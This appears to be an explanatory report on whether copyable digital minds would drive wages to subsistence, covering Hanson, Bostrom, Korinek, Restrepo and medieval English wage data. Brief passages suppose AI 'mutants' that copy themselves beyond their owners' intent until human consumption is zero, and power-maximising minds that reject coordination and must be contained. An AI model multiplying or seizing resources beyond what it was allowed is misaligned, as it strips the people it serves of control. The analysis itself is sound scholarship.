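# Malthusian competition among digital minds as a permanent end state

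## What the scenario says and where it came from

Malthusian competition among digital minds is a hypothetical state in which minds that run on computers multiply until their earnings only just pay for the machines they run on. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, illustrates it with a contract lawyer whose mind exists as software. Suppose clients offer her more work than she can do, at a fee far above what her hardware costs to run. She can start a copy of herself in minutes. The copy needs no childhood or law school, knows everything she knew when it was made, and can bid for the same jobs. Another copy is worth starting as long as the fee exceeds what a copy needs to live on. Hanson concluded that even a few lawyers who reason this way would push the wage for contract law down to nearly the lowest that any of them would accept. A large share of contract lawyers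 would then be copies of one person.

The scenario extends this picture to every trade, with nobody limiting the copying. In its bleakest version, the minds that do best devote no time or resources to leisure, friendship or anything else that does not help them compete. Over many rounds of copying they displace the rest, perhaps until consciousness disappears, and the loss is permanent. Hanson did not go that far, and expected most uploads to value their lives even when those lives were hard or short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the bleak version in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), but only as a possibility. He saw no strong reason for or against treating it as the default course of events.

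### The terms

A *digital mind* is a mind that runs on computer hardware, whatever its origin. The definition leaves open whether the mind feels anything; Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say only that some digital minds might be sentient. An *emulation* (also "em" or "upload") is a digital mind that reproduces one particular human brain. In Bostrom's outline, technicians would freeze and slice the brain, scan the slices at high resolution, use software to reconstruct a 3D map of the neurons and their connections, and then run that map using models of how neurons behave. Hanson compares this to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. The argument does not depend on brain scanning. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December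 2025), recounts the same worry about AI systems that replicate very quickly.

A *lineage* is all the copies that descend from one original digital mind. Hanson (2016) calls this a "clan" in *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy of emulations. The *subsistence cost* of a digital mind is the income it needs to pay for its hardware, energy and upkeep. A mind that earns only this much is poor in an accounting sense, but Hanson argues that this need not involve hunger, pain or sickness. The subsistence cost may be far below what a human body needs, so Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that wages at that level could be too low for humans to survive on.

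A *fixed factor* is an input that nobody can make more of, such as land, sunlight or matter within reach. *Rent* is the income the owner of a fixed factor earns because the factor is scarce. Computer chips are not a fixed factor while factories can still build more of them, but the energy and raw material they require eventually are. Space travel only postpones this limit. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of the time elapsed, whereas unrestricted copying would make the population grow exponentially, which eventually outpaces any power.

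A world is *multipolar* if it has many independent powers and no authority above them. A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) adds that this power must be able to prevent threats to its own existence and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation. A world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a moral code that nearly everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

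In the mathematics of random processes, an *absorbing state* is one that a system never leaves once it has entered it. A *metastable* state, by contrast, lasts a long time but has some chance of ending in each period. A regime with a one per cent chance of collapse per century would look permanent to anyone living in it, yet its chance of lasting five hundred centuries is below one per cent. Writers on the long-term future often use a looser word, lock-in, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* applies to arrangements that become "effectively permanent".

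### Malthus's mechanism

The scenario's central argument dates from 1798, when Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population*. He argued that an unchecked human population doubles every twenty-five years, as he believed the American one had done. He thought farmers could at best add a constant quantity of food in each of those periods. He calculated that if Britain started with seven million people and just enough food for them, after a century it would have 112 million people and food for 35 million.

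Malthus's argument depends less on these sums than on the feedback he went on to describe, in which higher income increases the population and the larger population lowers income again. If the population grows to eight million on food that comfortably supports seven million, each person has, on average, seven-eighths of the former ration. Labourers outnumber the available jobs, so wages fall while the price of food rises, and people must work harder for the same living. Couples put off marriage, families struggle to raise children, and the population stops growing. Meanwhile, cheap labour encourages farmers to hire more hands, break new ground and manure the old fields, until there is again enough for everyone to live tolerably. Couples then become less reluctant to marry, and the cycle repeats.

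Two conditions keep this loop going. The population must grow whenever income per head is above some level, and income per head must fall as the population grows, because at least one factor of production is fixed. Under these conditions, a better plough eventually leads to a larger population without making people richer. Growth stops at a *Malthusian equilibrium*, where income per head is just enough to sustain the population. People need not be starving at this point. Malthus observed that before having children, people consider whether they can support a family without losing social rank. The more income they require before having children, the higher the income at which growth stops.

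Hanson compares an emulation deciding whether to make a copy to a parent deciding whether to have a child. It weighs the cost, the life the copy could afford, and how much it wants another being like itself around. But copying is much faster than human reproduction. A human couple can produce about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to mature, while Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less. If it doubled every day and had enough hardware, a single mind would become about a billion in thirty days. No economy grows that fast, so Bostrom expects that a welfare programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income, with no limit on copying, would go bankrupt very quickly. A copy that runs out of money can also be replaced abruptly, because it loses the machine it runs on and the machine's owner or creditor can load another mind at once.

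Incomes have risen enormously since Malthus wrote. Bostrom attributes this to two limits on population growth. People reproduce slowly, and most do not want as many children as they could support. Copying digital minds removes the first limit immediately. Whether the second holds depends on which minds do the copying, so predicting wages also requires predicting which minds evolution will favor.

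The scenario's population mechanism comes from Malthus, who described it in 1798. Hanson applied it to uploads in 1994 and added that their values would evolve. In 2004 Bostrom asked whether consciousness and enjoyment would survive such evolution. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 17* summarise, placed the problem among the multipolar outcomes of advanced AI. *The Age of Em* (2016) described in detail a society living near subsistence cost. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguished losses that rivals could agree to avoid from the harder case of rivals who want growth for its own sake.

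### Four claims in one

The full scenario joins four claims. The wage claim is that, where copying is cheap and unrestricted, competition brings a digital mind's earnings down to its subsistence cost. The selection claim is that traits that cost more than they earn then disappear, because minds without them spread faster. *Selection* here means any change in the make-up of a population caused by some inheritable traits spreading faster than others. The permanence claim is that the resulting state never ends. The no-escape claim is that no coordination could prevent this state or end it. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, given the ones before it, should give the whole scenario about 24 per cent.

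In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that wages "barely cover the cost for an em to exist". He assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs, and that ems have not organised to avoid competing with one another. He states both assumptions in the book, in a passage that Econlib's review reproduces.

Wages could fall this far without the population losing its taste for leisure or its consciousness, because selection requires heritable differences. If every digital worker were an exact copy of one woman who loves music, the copies might earn no more than their subsistence cost and have little time to listen, but their love of music would persist because no rival lineage would lack it. Bostrom grants that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfectly faithful, but he doubts that this would be enough to prevent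 selection. Minds also change by learning and adding new abilities, and some people alive today would already copy themselves freely and give up leisure to do it. A trait might also survive because it puts its bearers at no disadvantage. Carlsmith leaves open whether every intelligent mind that can model itself is conscious, in which case competition could not eliminate consciousness.

The strict version of the wage claim depends on some selection for willingness to work for low wages, which is a much weaker assumption than selection against consciousness. In Hanson's account, if values stayed as they are, the population would stop growing once wages fell so low that almost no capable upload thought copies were worth making. For most present-day people, that wage is well above subsistence. Wages fall further because the minds that accept less make more copies. The selection claim does not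 depend on the wage claim. As Bostrom notes, minds that value enjoyment could keep their numbers and property and still shrink steadily as a share of the total.

Even if selection does produce a Malthusian economy of digital minds, that economy might be temporary. In 1994 Hanson expected the upload era to end once engineers could build human-level AI at a competitive cost, or could substantially redesign emulated minds. In *The Age of Em* he extrapolates from earlier economic eras and estimates that the era would last a year or two. Two years would feel like two thousand to an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, but that is still not permanent. The next era might be another Malthusian economy with different inhabitants. A defender of the permanence claim therefore has to specify what would last: emulations, low wages, or unrestricted competition itself.

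Even if Malthusian competition is an absorbing state, which nobody can leave, the world may be able to avoid entering it. This is roughly Bostrom's position. He thinks that a singleton could change which traits succeed, for example by taxing the minds that sacrifice everything to output and subsidising the others, but that no lesser power could do so for long. Hanson agrees that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the low wages, though it would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage. Carlsmith distinguishes rivals who all dislike a wasteful race, and so can agree to stop it, from a mind that values growth for its own sake, which this report calls a *power maximiser*. A power maximiser has no reason to sign such an agreement, so others would have to prevent or contain it. The no-escape claim is therefore hard to defend, because one has to show that agreement,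 prevention and containment would all fail.

### Who owns the copies

The meaning of the four claims depends on who receives a copy's earnings. Suppose first that copies own themselves, as Hanson's lawyer does. A new copy borrows money to buy its hardware, earns a wage, repays the loan and keeps whatever is left. All four claims then apply without changes, because the wage is the copy's own income and the traits at stake belong to the competing minds. Wages can be low even when total wealth is great, since lenders collect interest and owners of fixed factors collect rent. Hanson therefore advised ordinary people to hold shares and property and not to rely on their ability to work.

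Copies that other people own receive no ordinary wage. The owner pays for the upkeep and sells the work, so the claim about wages becomes a claim about prices. Rival owners undercut one another until an hour of a copy's work sells for about what it costs to run the copy for an hour. By this reasoning, Hanson finds that em slavery is possible but that low em wages remove most of the profit. The conclusion depends on rivalry between owners. A firm with the only copies of an exceptionally able mind could charge well above cost, much as software companies do today, and Hanson foresaw that some lineages might centralise their decisions about copying to control prices.

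The selection claim still applies to owned copies, but the traits that spread are those that owners and their customers want in a worker. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 18* report Bostrom's suggestion that AI minds might live much like slaves even if they are not legally slaves, and that selection might favour minds that like living that way. In the discussion below the notes, one participant objected that most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves. Another replied that people who must do work they hate to survive are not so different. The objection seems right to a point, because a self-owned copy on a subsistence wage can at least refuse a job or decline to make another copy, while an owned copy may have neither choice.

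Unconscious software cannot be poor, so the fall of its price to its running cost is ordinary competition, and the wage claim matters only for the people and conscious minds who sell the same services. According to *Superintelligence 17*, human labour in such a market would earn about what its machine substitute costs. The selection claim then applies to whoever directs the software rather than to the software itself. Carlsmith illustrates how labour can be separate from the values behind it with the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the values behind it are the parents', and the children are what those values are about. Mindless software could likewise do all the work in a world that is good for its inhabitants, provided that owners with decent values keep enough resources. Those owners would also be under competitive pressure, since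 an owner who reinvests everything will tend to outgrow one who spends part of the proceeds on children or music. The permanence and no-escape claims then concern this contest between owners.

Bostrom describes two dystopias. In one, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. In the other, the population begins as uploads, who outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their personal lives, until there may be no conscious being left for the modules to serve.

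## Economic models of wages when workers can be copied

The wage claim can hold even if nearly every worker refuses to make copies. In the full version of Hanson's argument, the contract lawyer neither wants nor minds having more people like herself around. Someone else offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while she kept her spouse, job and favourite painting. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

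Hanson then removes the benefactor and lets the copy borrow the money for its brain and body. Suppose contract law pays 100 a year, the repayments come to 30, and the lawyer thinks a copy needs another 20 to live on. The copy earns 50 more than it needs, so it is worth making. Hanson also allows that the lawyer may enjoy a copy's company and dislike the extra competition. Together, these considerations determine the lowest expected income at which she would make another copy. If that income is 50, she and the copies who think like her will keep making copies until the wage falls to 50.

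Even if 999 out of 1,000 lawyers would never do this, the wage falls to 50, because the one who is willing can supply any number of workers at that price. Many of the other 999 lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than before. Each copy still keeps 20 to live on, and closing that gap would require selection for cheaper workers.

Some frictions would slow the process. Early uploads would lack ordinary bodies, and a thousand copies of one person might run short of new ideas in a creative trade. Most jobs also take time to learn, largely by working alongside people who already do them. Hanson thinks copies would still enter trades where no upload has experience, provided the wage covered the cost of learning and someone would lend the money.

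Hanson later gave a fuller formula in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. The wage for a type of job falls to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training one em divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If hardware costs 1,000 a year and training costs a million, training adds 1,000 per copy in a trade with 1,000 copies, but only 1 per copy in a trade with a million. Training costs therefore raise wages much only in small trades, and the extra pay goes to whoever financed the training.

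The hardware cost of an hour of work depends partly on how much the mind rests. An em that works eight hours and rests for sixteen needs three times as much hardware per hour of work as a copy that works eight hours and then ends. Hanson expected most em workers to be short-lived copies because of this saving. Subsistence cost therefore depends partly on what a mind will tolerate, since it includes any rest the mind insists on.

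### Wages tied to the price of computers

The lawyer's story concerns a single trade. In 2001 Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put machine workers into a standard model of the whole economy:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, where L = H + U

Y is output and A is the general level of technology. Labour L is human labour H plus the labour U of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to an input, so if labour's exponent α is 0.25, one per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent. Competition sets the wage equal to the *marginal product* of labour, which is the output that one more worker adds.

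Computers get steadily cheaper in this model, and investors buy whatever earns the highest return. At first a machine worker would cost more than its wages could repay, so nobody builds one, and human wages rise along with output per person. Eventually a machine worker yields as good a return as an ordinary computer. From then on investors build both and keep the two returns equal, which ties the wage to the price of computers, so that if the price halves every two years, the wage does too.

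Hanson chose what he regarded as conservative figures: exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for other capital and 0.02 for ordinary computers, technology improving by 1 per cent a year, the human population growing by 1.5 per cent a year, and computer prices halving every two years. Output grows by 4.3 per cent a year without machine workers, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 per cent a year with them, doubling every 18 months. For wages to halve every two years at the faster rate, the number of workers has to double about every ten months.

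Human incomes could still rise quickly even as wages fall toward zero. If people keep a constant fraction of all capital, including a claim on what machine workers earn, their income grows in line with total output. Wages can also recover if people insist on humans for some services, perhaps because human service carries status. In one version of Hanson's model, such work keeps an exponent of 0.05 in the production function. Human wages then rise with world output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

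The three exponents in the main version add up to 0.77. Doubling every listed input therefore less than doubles output, as if some unlisted input, such as land, had stayed fixed. Hanson assumed this to keep growth steady and did not explore it further, although the assumption matters a great deal.

### What a fixed factor changes

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) uses a simpler equation, Y = F(K, H + M), where M now stands for machine labour. Human and machine workers are perfect substitutes. The economy has *constant returns to scale*, meaning that doubling both capital and labour doubles output.

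For example, if output is the square root of the product of capital and labour, an economy with 100 units of capital and 100 human workers produces 100 units of output and the wage is 0.5. Adding one machine worker raises output by about 0.5, which the machine worker receives as its wage. Labour also becomes slightly less scarce, which lowers the wage, so the human workers lose about 0.25 in total and the owners of capital gain the same amount. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that this transfer is zero-sum for any equation of this kind.

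If 300 machine workers are added and capital stays at 100, output rises to 200 and the wage falls to 0.25. But factories can produce more capital too. Once capital has also quadrupled, output is 400 and the wage is back at 0.5. The human workers' share of output has fallen from a half to an eighth, but each earns as much as before. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that wages may be unchanged in the simplest case, where capital adjusts without friction, but may dip if capital adjusts slowly.

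Suppose instead that the 100 units are land. Nobody can make more land, so the wage stays at 0.25 until more machine workers arrive, and each new batch lowers it further. Landowners collect the gain as rent. The bleak reading of the wage claim therefore depends on workers needing something whose supply can't keep up with their numbers. If everything they need to be productive can multiply as fast as they do, growth in their numbers alone does not make them poor.

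Copies are in a worse position than human workers even when capital is reproducible. Investors keep building machine workers as long as they earn more than ordinary capital, so a copy that borrowed to buy its hardware earns just enough to service the loan, however high the wage is. Reproducible capital keeps wages from falling as copies multiply, but everyone's wage still falls when copies become cheaper to build. If a machine worker costs as much to build as one unit of capital, investors in the example hold equal numbers of each and the wage is 0.5. If its cost drops to a quarter of that, they build four workers for each unit of capital and the wage falls to 0.25.

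It also does not protect people from scarcity in the things they buy. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that a worker whose wage buys as many manufactured goods as before may still be worse off if rich owners bid up the price of land for housing.

A fixed factor surely exists, but it might be a long time before it constrains the economy. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) was certain that computing power would become much cheaper within a few years, although a leading Nvidia chip then cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make it. Skyscrapers economise on land, and new technology gives access to more energy and raw materials. In the very long run, Korinek expects matter, or equivalently energy, to be the last irreproducible factor.

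### A worked equilibrium

A small model can show the full mechanism. Suppose there is one unit of a fixed factor, such as land, and output is Y = L^0.5, where L is the number of digital minds. (A unit of L could be a million minds.) The wage is the marginal product of labour, 0.5/L^0.5. Each mind has a subsistence cost of 0.1, and copying continues as long as the wage exceeds that cost.

With 4 minds the wage is 0.25, so another copy is well worth making. With 16 it is 0.125. At 25 the wage falls to 0.1, which just covers the cost of keeping a mind alive, and copying stops. Output is then 5. The minds earn 2.5, all of which they spend on staying alive, and the landowners receive the other 2.5 as rent.

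Suppose engineers then halve the subsistence cost to 0.05. The 25 minds briefly earn twice what they need, so copying resumes until there are 100. Output doubles to 10, rent doubles to 5, and the wage falls to 0.05. If engineers instead double the economy's productivity and the subsistence cost stays the same, the population again grows to 100, and the wage returns to its original level. In both cases, better technology produces more minds and more rent, but no mind earns more than it needs.

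| Case | Minds | Output | Wage | Total rent | Income per mind if only wages count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25 | 5 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.10 |
| Subsistence cost halved | 100 | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Productivity doubled | 100 | 20 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.10 |

The last column depends on the minds owning no land. Suppose instead that the 25 minds at the starting point own it in equal parts. Each now receives 0.1 in wages, which is just enough to live on, and another 0.1 in rent. If a new copy gets no share of the land, it would have to live on its wage alone, so nobody has a reason to make one, and the 25 can stay comfortable indefinitely. If every new copy gets an equal share, copying continues until each mind's wages and rent together fall to 0.1. That happens at 100 minds, each receiving 0.05 in wages and 0.05 in rent, which leaves no rich landowners and everyone at subsistence.

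Low wages therefore don't necessarily mean low incomes. Wages depend on how many minds compete for work, but whether anyone is poor also depends on who owns the fixed factor and whether new copies acquire a claim to it.

### Humans and machines as rival populations

People and digital minds have different subsistence costs, and an economy could contain both. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models both in the same way, as populations that supply labour, use up resources, and grow or shrink depending on how much they get per head. The same equations describe machines that maximise some goal and machines that merely multiply when they have resources, so the mathematics does not depend on whether the machines have preferences.

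In his simplest example, output depends on a fixed factor and the sum of human and machine labour, so the numbers from the last example still apply. If each human needs 0.1 to subsist, and humans share all the rent, a world without machines can sustain at most 100 people, each earning a wage of 0.05 and receiving 0.05 in rent. Adding a machine that does the same work raises this maximum only if the machine needs less than the 0.05 it would add to output. If machines need more than that, the human population is largest when there are none.

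Now suppose a machine worker needs only 0.01. If humans own all the land, they do best by letting machines multiply until the wage falls to 0.01. There are then about 2,220 machines and 278 humans, and output is 50. The human wage is now only a tenth of what a person needs, but humans also collect 25 in rent, so nearly three times as many of them can live as before.

Korinek offers two readings of the machines' position in this outcome. Humans may own everything, including the machines, or the machines may be "emancipated but broke", meaning that each is free and earns its full marginal product but has nothing left after upkeep. The quantities are the same in both readings, so giving digital minds ownership of themselves would not raise their incomes as long as somebody else held the fixed factor and copying stayed free.

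At the opposite extreme, the machines own all the land. The economy would then have 10,000 machines, no people, and an output of 100. Korinek stresses that this economy would function well, with machines producing for other machines, and rejects as a fallacy the idea that production needs human customers.

If machines keep improving, humans dwindle to zero in Korinek's model unless one of three conditions holds:

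1. Humans stay at the arrangement that is best for them, which means that machines never acquire property rights in the fixed factors.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into human consumption goods.
3. Machines need some good that only human labour can produce.

The condition about fixed factors looks hard to satisfy, since food and computing both need land and energy. The condition about human labour fails if machines can do every job. The remaining condition concerns property. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that people would sell their holdings to machines, which may be more patient and may earn more from the same land, and so would outbid other humans for it. The human population could decline without famine if many couples decided that, given the price of space and education, they could not afford children.

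Ownership may also fail if owners cannot recognise what they own. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) summarises a model by Ely and Szentes in which AI can produce either goods for humans or more AI. Some "mutant" machines tend to make more than one copy of themselves, and buyers cannot perfectly tell them from machines that work as intended. Prices then no longer direct resources to where people want them. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption is zero. This is only a theoretical result, but it suggests that legal title is not enough to meet the property condition.

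### Whether growth could keep ahead of copying

In the worked example, the wage rises whenever productivity grows more than half as fast as the population. If productivity grows by 10 per cent a year, wages rise as long as copying increases the population by less than about 20 per cent a year. Industrial economies escaped the Malthusian trap in roughly this way, and an economy of digital minds could in principle do the same for a time.

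Bostrom's comparison of exponential copying with expansion at the speed of light suggests that this could not last. The volume within reach would grow as the cube of the time elapsed, so its growth rate would fall to 0.3 per cent a year after 1,000 years and 0.0003 per cent after a million. A population growing by 0.1 per cent a year would be growing faster than its resources after about 3,000 years.

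Resources per head could shrink without making anyone poorer if technology kept getting more out of each unit. The research group Epoch AI argues that this cannot continue forever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Epoch AI therefore expects two regimes. While technology is far from its physical limits, adding humans and AIs also adds inventors, and wages may rise. Near those limits, innovation nearly stops, scarce inputs limit output, and more workers mean lower wages.

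These two arguments correctly show that income per head cannot grow forever if the population does. They don't establish whether digital minds would keep copying themselves, or when income per head would stop growing.

The dates depend heavily on the fixed factor's share of income. In the worked example, land takes half. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay of December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell puts the present share of natural resources in world income at about 5 per cent. If the share stayed at 5 per cent and all other inputs grew together, doubling the population would lower wages by only about 3 per cent. Halving wages would take a millionfold increase in population, or 40 years of growth if hardware doubles every two years. But the share would probably rise. Korinek and Stiglitz note that land's share rises over time if other inputs are poor substitutes for it, and Trammell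 presumes that it would approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

Epoch AI guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The 20-year estimate reflects a different bottleneck, a temporary shortage of equipment. Computing hardware can multiply much faster than railways or factories, so for a time there could be more AI workers than the economy has the equipment to employ well.

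Some commentators reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that they give up less by doing it than a machine would. Epoch AI and Korinek both agree, but they argue that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade and sets no lower limit on wages. Korinek's example is the horse, which kept its comparative advantage over humans after the combustion engine arrived but still lost most of its economic value.

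Korinek describes four simulations from work with Donghyun Suh, in which computers take over tasks in order of complexity. If full automation takes 20 years, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, the collapse begins in year three. If a burst of automation leaves some tasks to people permanently, wages recover because capital accumulates until labour is scarce again. If there are many such tasks and automation is slow, wages never collapse.

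### Lineages that limit their own numbers

Competition between copies is the other assumption that could fail. Suppose a single lineage supplies all the labour in the worked example and chooses how many minds to run so as to maximise its total earnings above subsistence. It stops at 6.25 minds instead of 25, and each earns 0.2, twice its subsistence cost. Copy families therefore have an economic reason to centralise their decisions about copying, as Hanson suggests they might.

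The advantage shrinks quickly when there are rivals. If two equally able lineages each choose their numbers separately, the wage falls to about 0.133. With ten lineages, it falls to about 0.105, only 5 per cent above subsistence. A lineage can keep its members comfortable if nobody else can do its job, or if it can agree with the few who can to limit copying. Such an agreement would be a private copying quota, and each party would be tempted to exceed its share.

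### High wages and vanishing shares

Recent work suggests that a wage equal to the cost of a copy could still be a good wage for a human. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, or *compute*. It separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production might be a bottleneck, and live theatre might be supplementary. In this model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

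Human wages then depend on how much compute it would take to replace the worker. If an hour of someone's work would take three units of compute and each unit earns 10, the hour is worth at most 30. Wages do not fall to zero, because compute stays scarce, but they stop rising with output. By Restrepo's figures, the compute needed to match all human brains could end up as less than one part in 10^26 of the total, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero.

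Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as in an economy without AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as people did before it, and add more to output than they subtracted by leaving. A competitive economy would already have made that improvement, so total wages cannot be lower.

The proof requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If land or energy were also fixed, the workers in the zone would have to compete with machines for it, and Restrepo acknowledges that the argument would no longer hold. He thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and because wages and rents combined would still rise. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less confident in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo. They regard constant returns to labour and compute alone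 as a strong assumption, since materials such as rare earths may limit growth. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers would start from partial automation and could end up worse off.

Restrepo's result is less favorable for a digital mind, because its work is worth only the compute the work requires, which is also what the mind costs to run. It could earn as much as a well-paid human in an immensely rich economy and have nothing left after paying for its compute. The strict claim that wages fall to the cost of running a copy therefore requires only free copying and willing copiers. The prediction that wages will be low by human standards requires either very cheap hardware or a fixed factor of production that has begun to limit output.

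If labour earns a vanishing share of income, how rich people are depends on what they own. Trammell accepts that absolute wages might be very high after full automation, but still expects extreme inequality. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and they would have only wages, transfers and charity to live on.

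A commenter on Trammell's essay objected that human owners might not keep their capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AIs would know better than people which ones to buy. If that is right, Hanson's condition that humans hold a constant fraction of capital would fail, and rising output would no longer protect them.

Some digital minds could be among the owners. A mind that started work while wages were high could save, buy land and live on the rent after wages had fallen. A copy that arrives later, whose wage only just covers its loan repayments, has nothing left to save.

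## What pre-industrial economies show

England between 1250 and 1860 offers an unusually good test of Malthus's mechanism, because plague repeatedly cut the number of workers without reducing the amount of land. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) compares the real wages of unskilled building workers with population, decade by decade. The population halved between 1300 and 1450, and the Black Death of 1348 was the worst of many plagues. Real wages rose by 161 per cent between 1270 and 1440. Then the population recovered, wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels.

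England had about as many workers in 1630 as in 1300, and they earned no more. They would have earned more if they had become more productive, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity growth was zero until about 1600. To measure how strongly population affected wages, they compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages at their old level. Each 1 per cent fall in population went with a wage rise of about 0.7 per cent.

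Daily wages probably exaggerate how much better off people became, since labourers seem to have worked fewer days after the Black Death. According to one disputed set of estimates for days worked, incomes rose by 70 per cent between 1270 and 1440. That is still a large gain, and population growth took well over a century to reverse it.

### A slow trap

Malthus's loop also requires the population to grow faster when incomes rise, and in England this response was weak. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade. If they assume that people always worked the same number of days, they cannot rule out a response of zero. They estimate that the population would need 116 years to recover half its losses from a plague if the number of days worked varied, and 354 years if it was constant.

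*Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World* (Deseau, 2023) estimates a half-life of 112 years for England by modelling how marriage, births within marriage and survival each responded to income. Deseau's estimates for many other countries between the eleventh and eighteenth centuries cluster around 120 years, though Spain's is below 50. Deseau reports that Madsen and colleagues found half-lives of only one to three decades across 17 countries. They had filled gaps in the historical data by interpolation, which Deseau avoided, but that alone does not prove them wrong. Most econometric work on pre-industrial Europe supports the slower estimates. According to VoxEU's *Taking Malthus seriously*, researchers often find that income affected population growth, but too weakly to stop wages from rising when technology improved.

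A Malthusian economy this sluggish can stay well above subsistence for centuries. Productivity growth pushes wages up, population growth pushes them down, and the wage settles where the two balance. In the model that Bouscasse and colleagues use, this happens at

log w = μ/(αγ) + constant,

where w is the wage, μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the weight of land in production, and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their figures for England before industrialisation, productivity growth of 3 per cent per decade would eventually double the wage, and 6 per cent would quadruple it. They think this explains the golden ages of Song China, ancient Rome and the Dutch Republic, which critics have often cited as evidence against Malthus.

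For digital minds the crucial number is γ, the number of times per decade that a population would double if its income were twice the level at which the population stops growing. The English figure is at most about 0.09. Suppose that for digital minds it is 9, which means one doubling every 13 months and is very slow for software. The 6 per cent growth that could quadruple English wages would then raise them by only about 1 per cent, and the half-life would shrink from 116 years to about one. Even if productivity doubled every decade, wages would settle only 17 per cent above the no-growth level, as long as land had the same weight as in medieval England. But if land's weight were only 0.05, the share of world income that Trammell attributes to natural resources today, wages would settle at between four and five times the no-growth level.

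### More people or richer people

Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, looked for the Malthusian mechanism across the world. If Malthus was right, societies with better technology before 1500 should have had denser populations but not higher incomes. Technology is hard to measure so far back, so they used the number of years since each country's inhabitants took up farming as a proxy, because early farmers had a head start in developing writing, metalworking and transport.

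Income estimates for 1500 exist for only 31 countries. Among these, a 1 per cent longer history of farming went with 1.34 per cent more people per square kilometre but only 0.16 per cent more income, and the income difference is small enough to be due to chance. Land that was 1 per cent more productive went with 0.58 per cent more people per square kilometre and 0.04 per cent more income. The pattern was much the same in the years 1 and 1000.

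Some other advantage could have caused both early farming and dense settlement. To check this, Ashraf and Galor used the number of local wild plant and animal species that people could domesticate, which influenced when farming began but should have had no separate effect on population thousands of years later. The effect on density grew to 2.08 per cent in this test of 96 countries. They had too few income figures to run the same test on income.

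The income estimate is based on only 31 countries, so it is highly uncertain, and an effect of up to about 0.4 per cent would fit the data. The results therefore suggest that better technology mainly increased population, but they do not rule out some rise in incomes.

The population figures are a bigger problem. They come from an atlas that McEvedy and Jones published in 1978, and Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, argues that most of its figures for years before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones gave totals for the Maghreb over two thousand years but admitted that they had no basis for calculating any before the nineteenth century. They often estimated how many people a place could feed from the kind of economy they thought it had. If they assumed that places with advanced farming were densely populated, they partly built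 in the correlation that Ashraf and Galor later found. Ashraf and Galor repeated their tests with Angus Maddison's population figures, but Guinnane points out that Maddison took many of the early ones from the same atlas. The English evidence deserves more weight because it draws on wage records and on counts from individual villages and manors.

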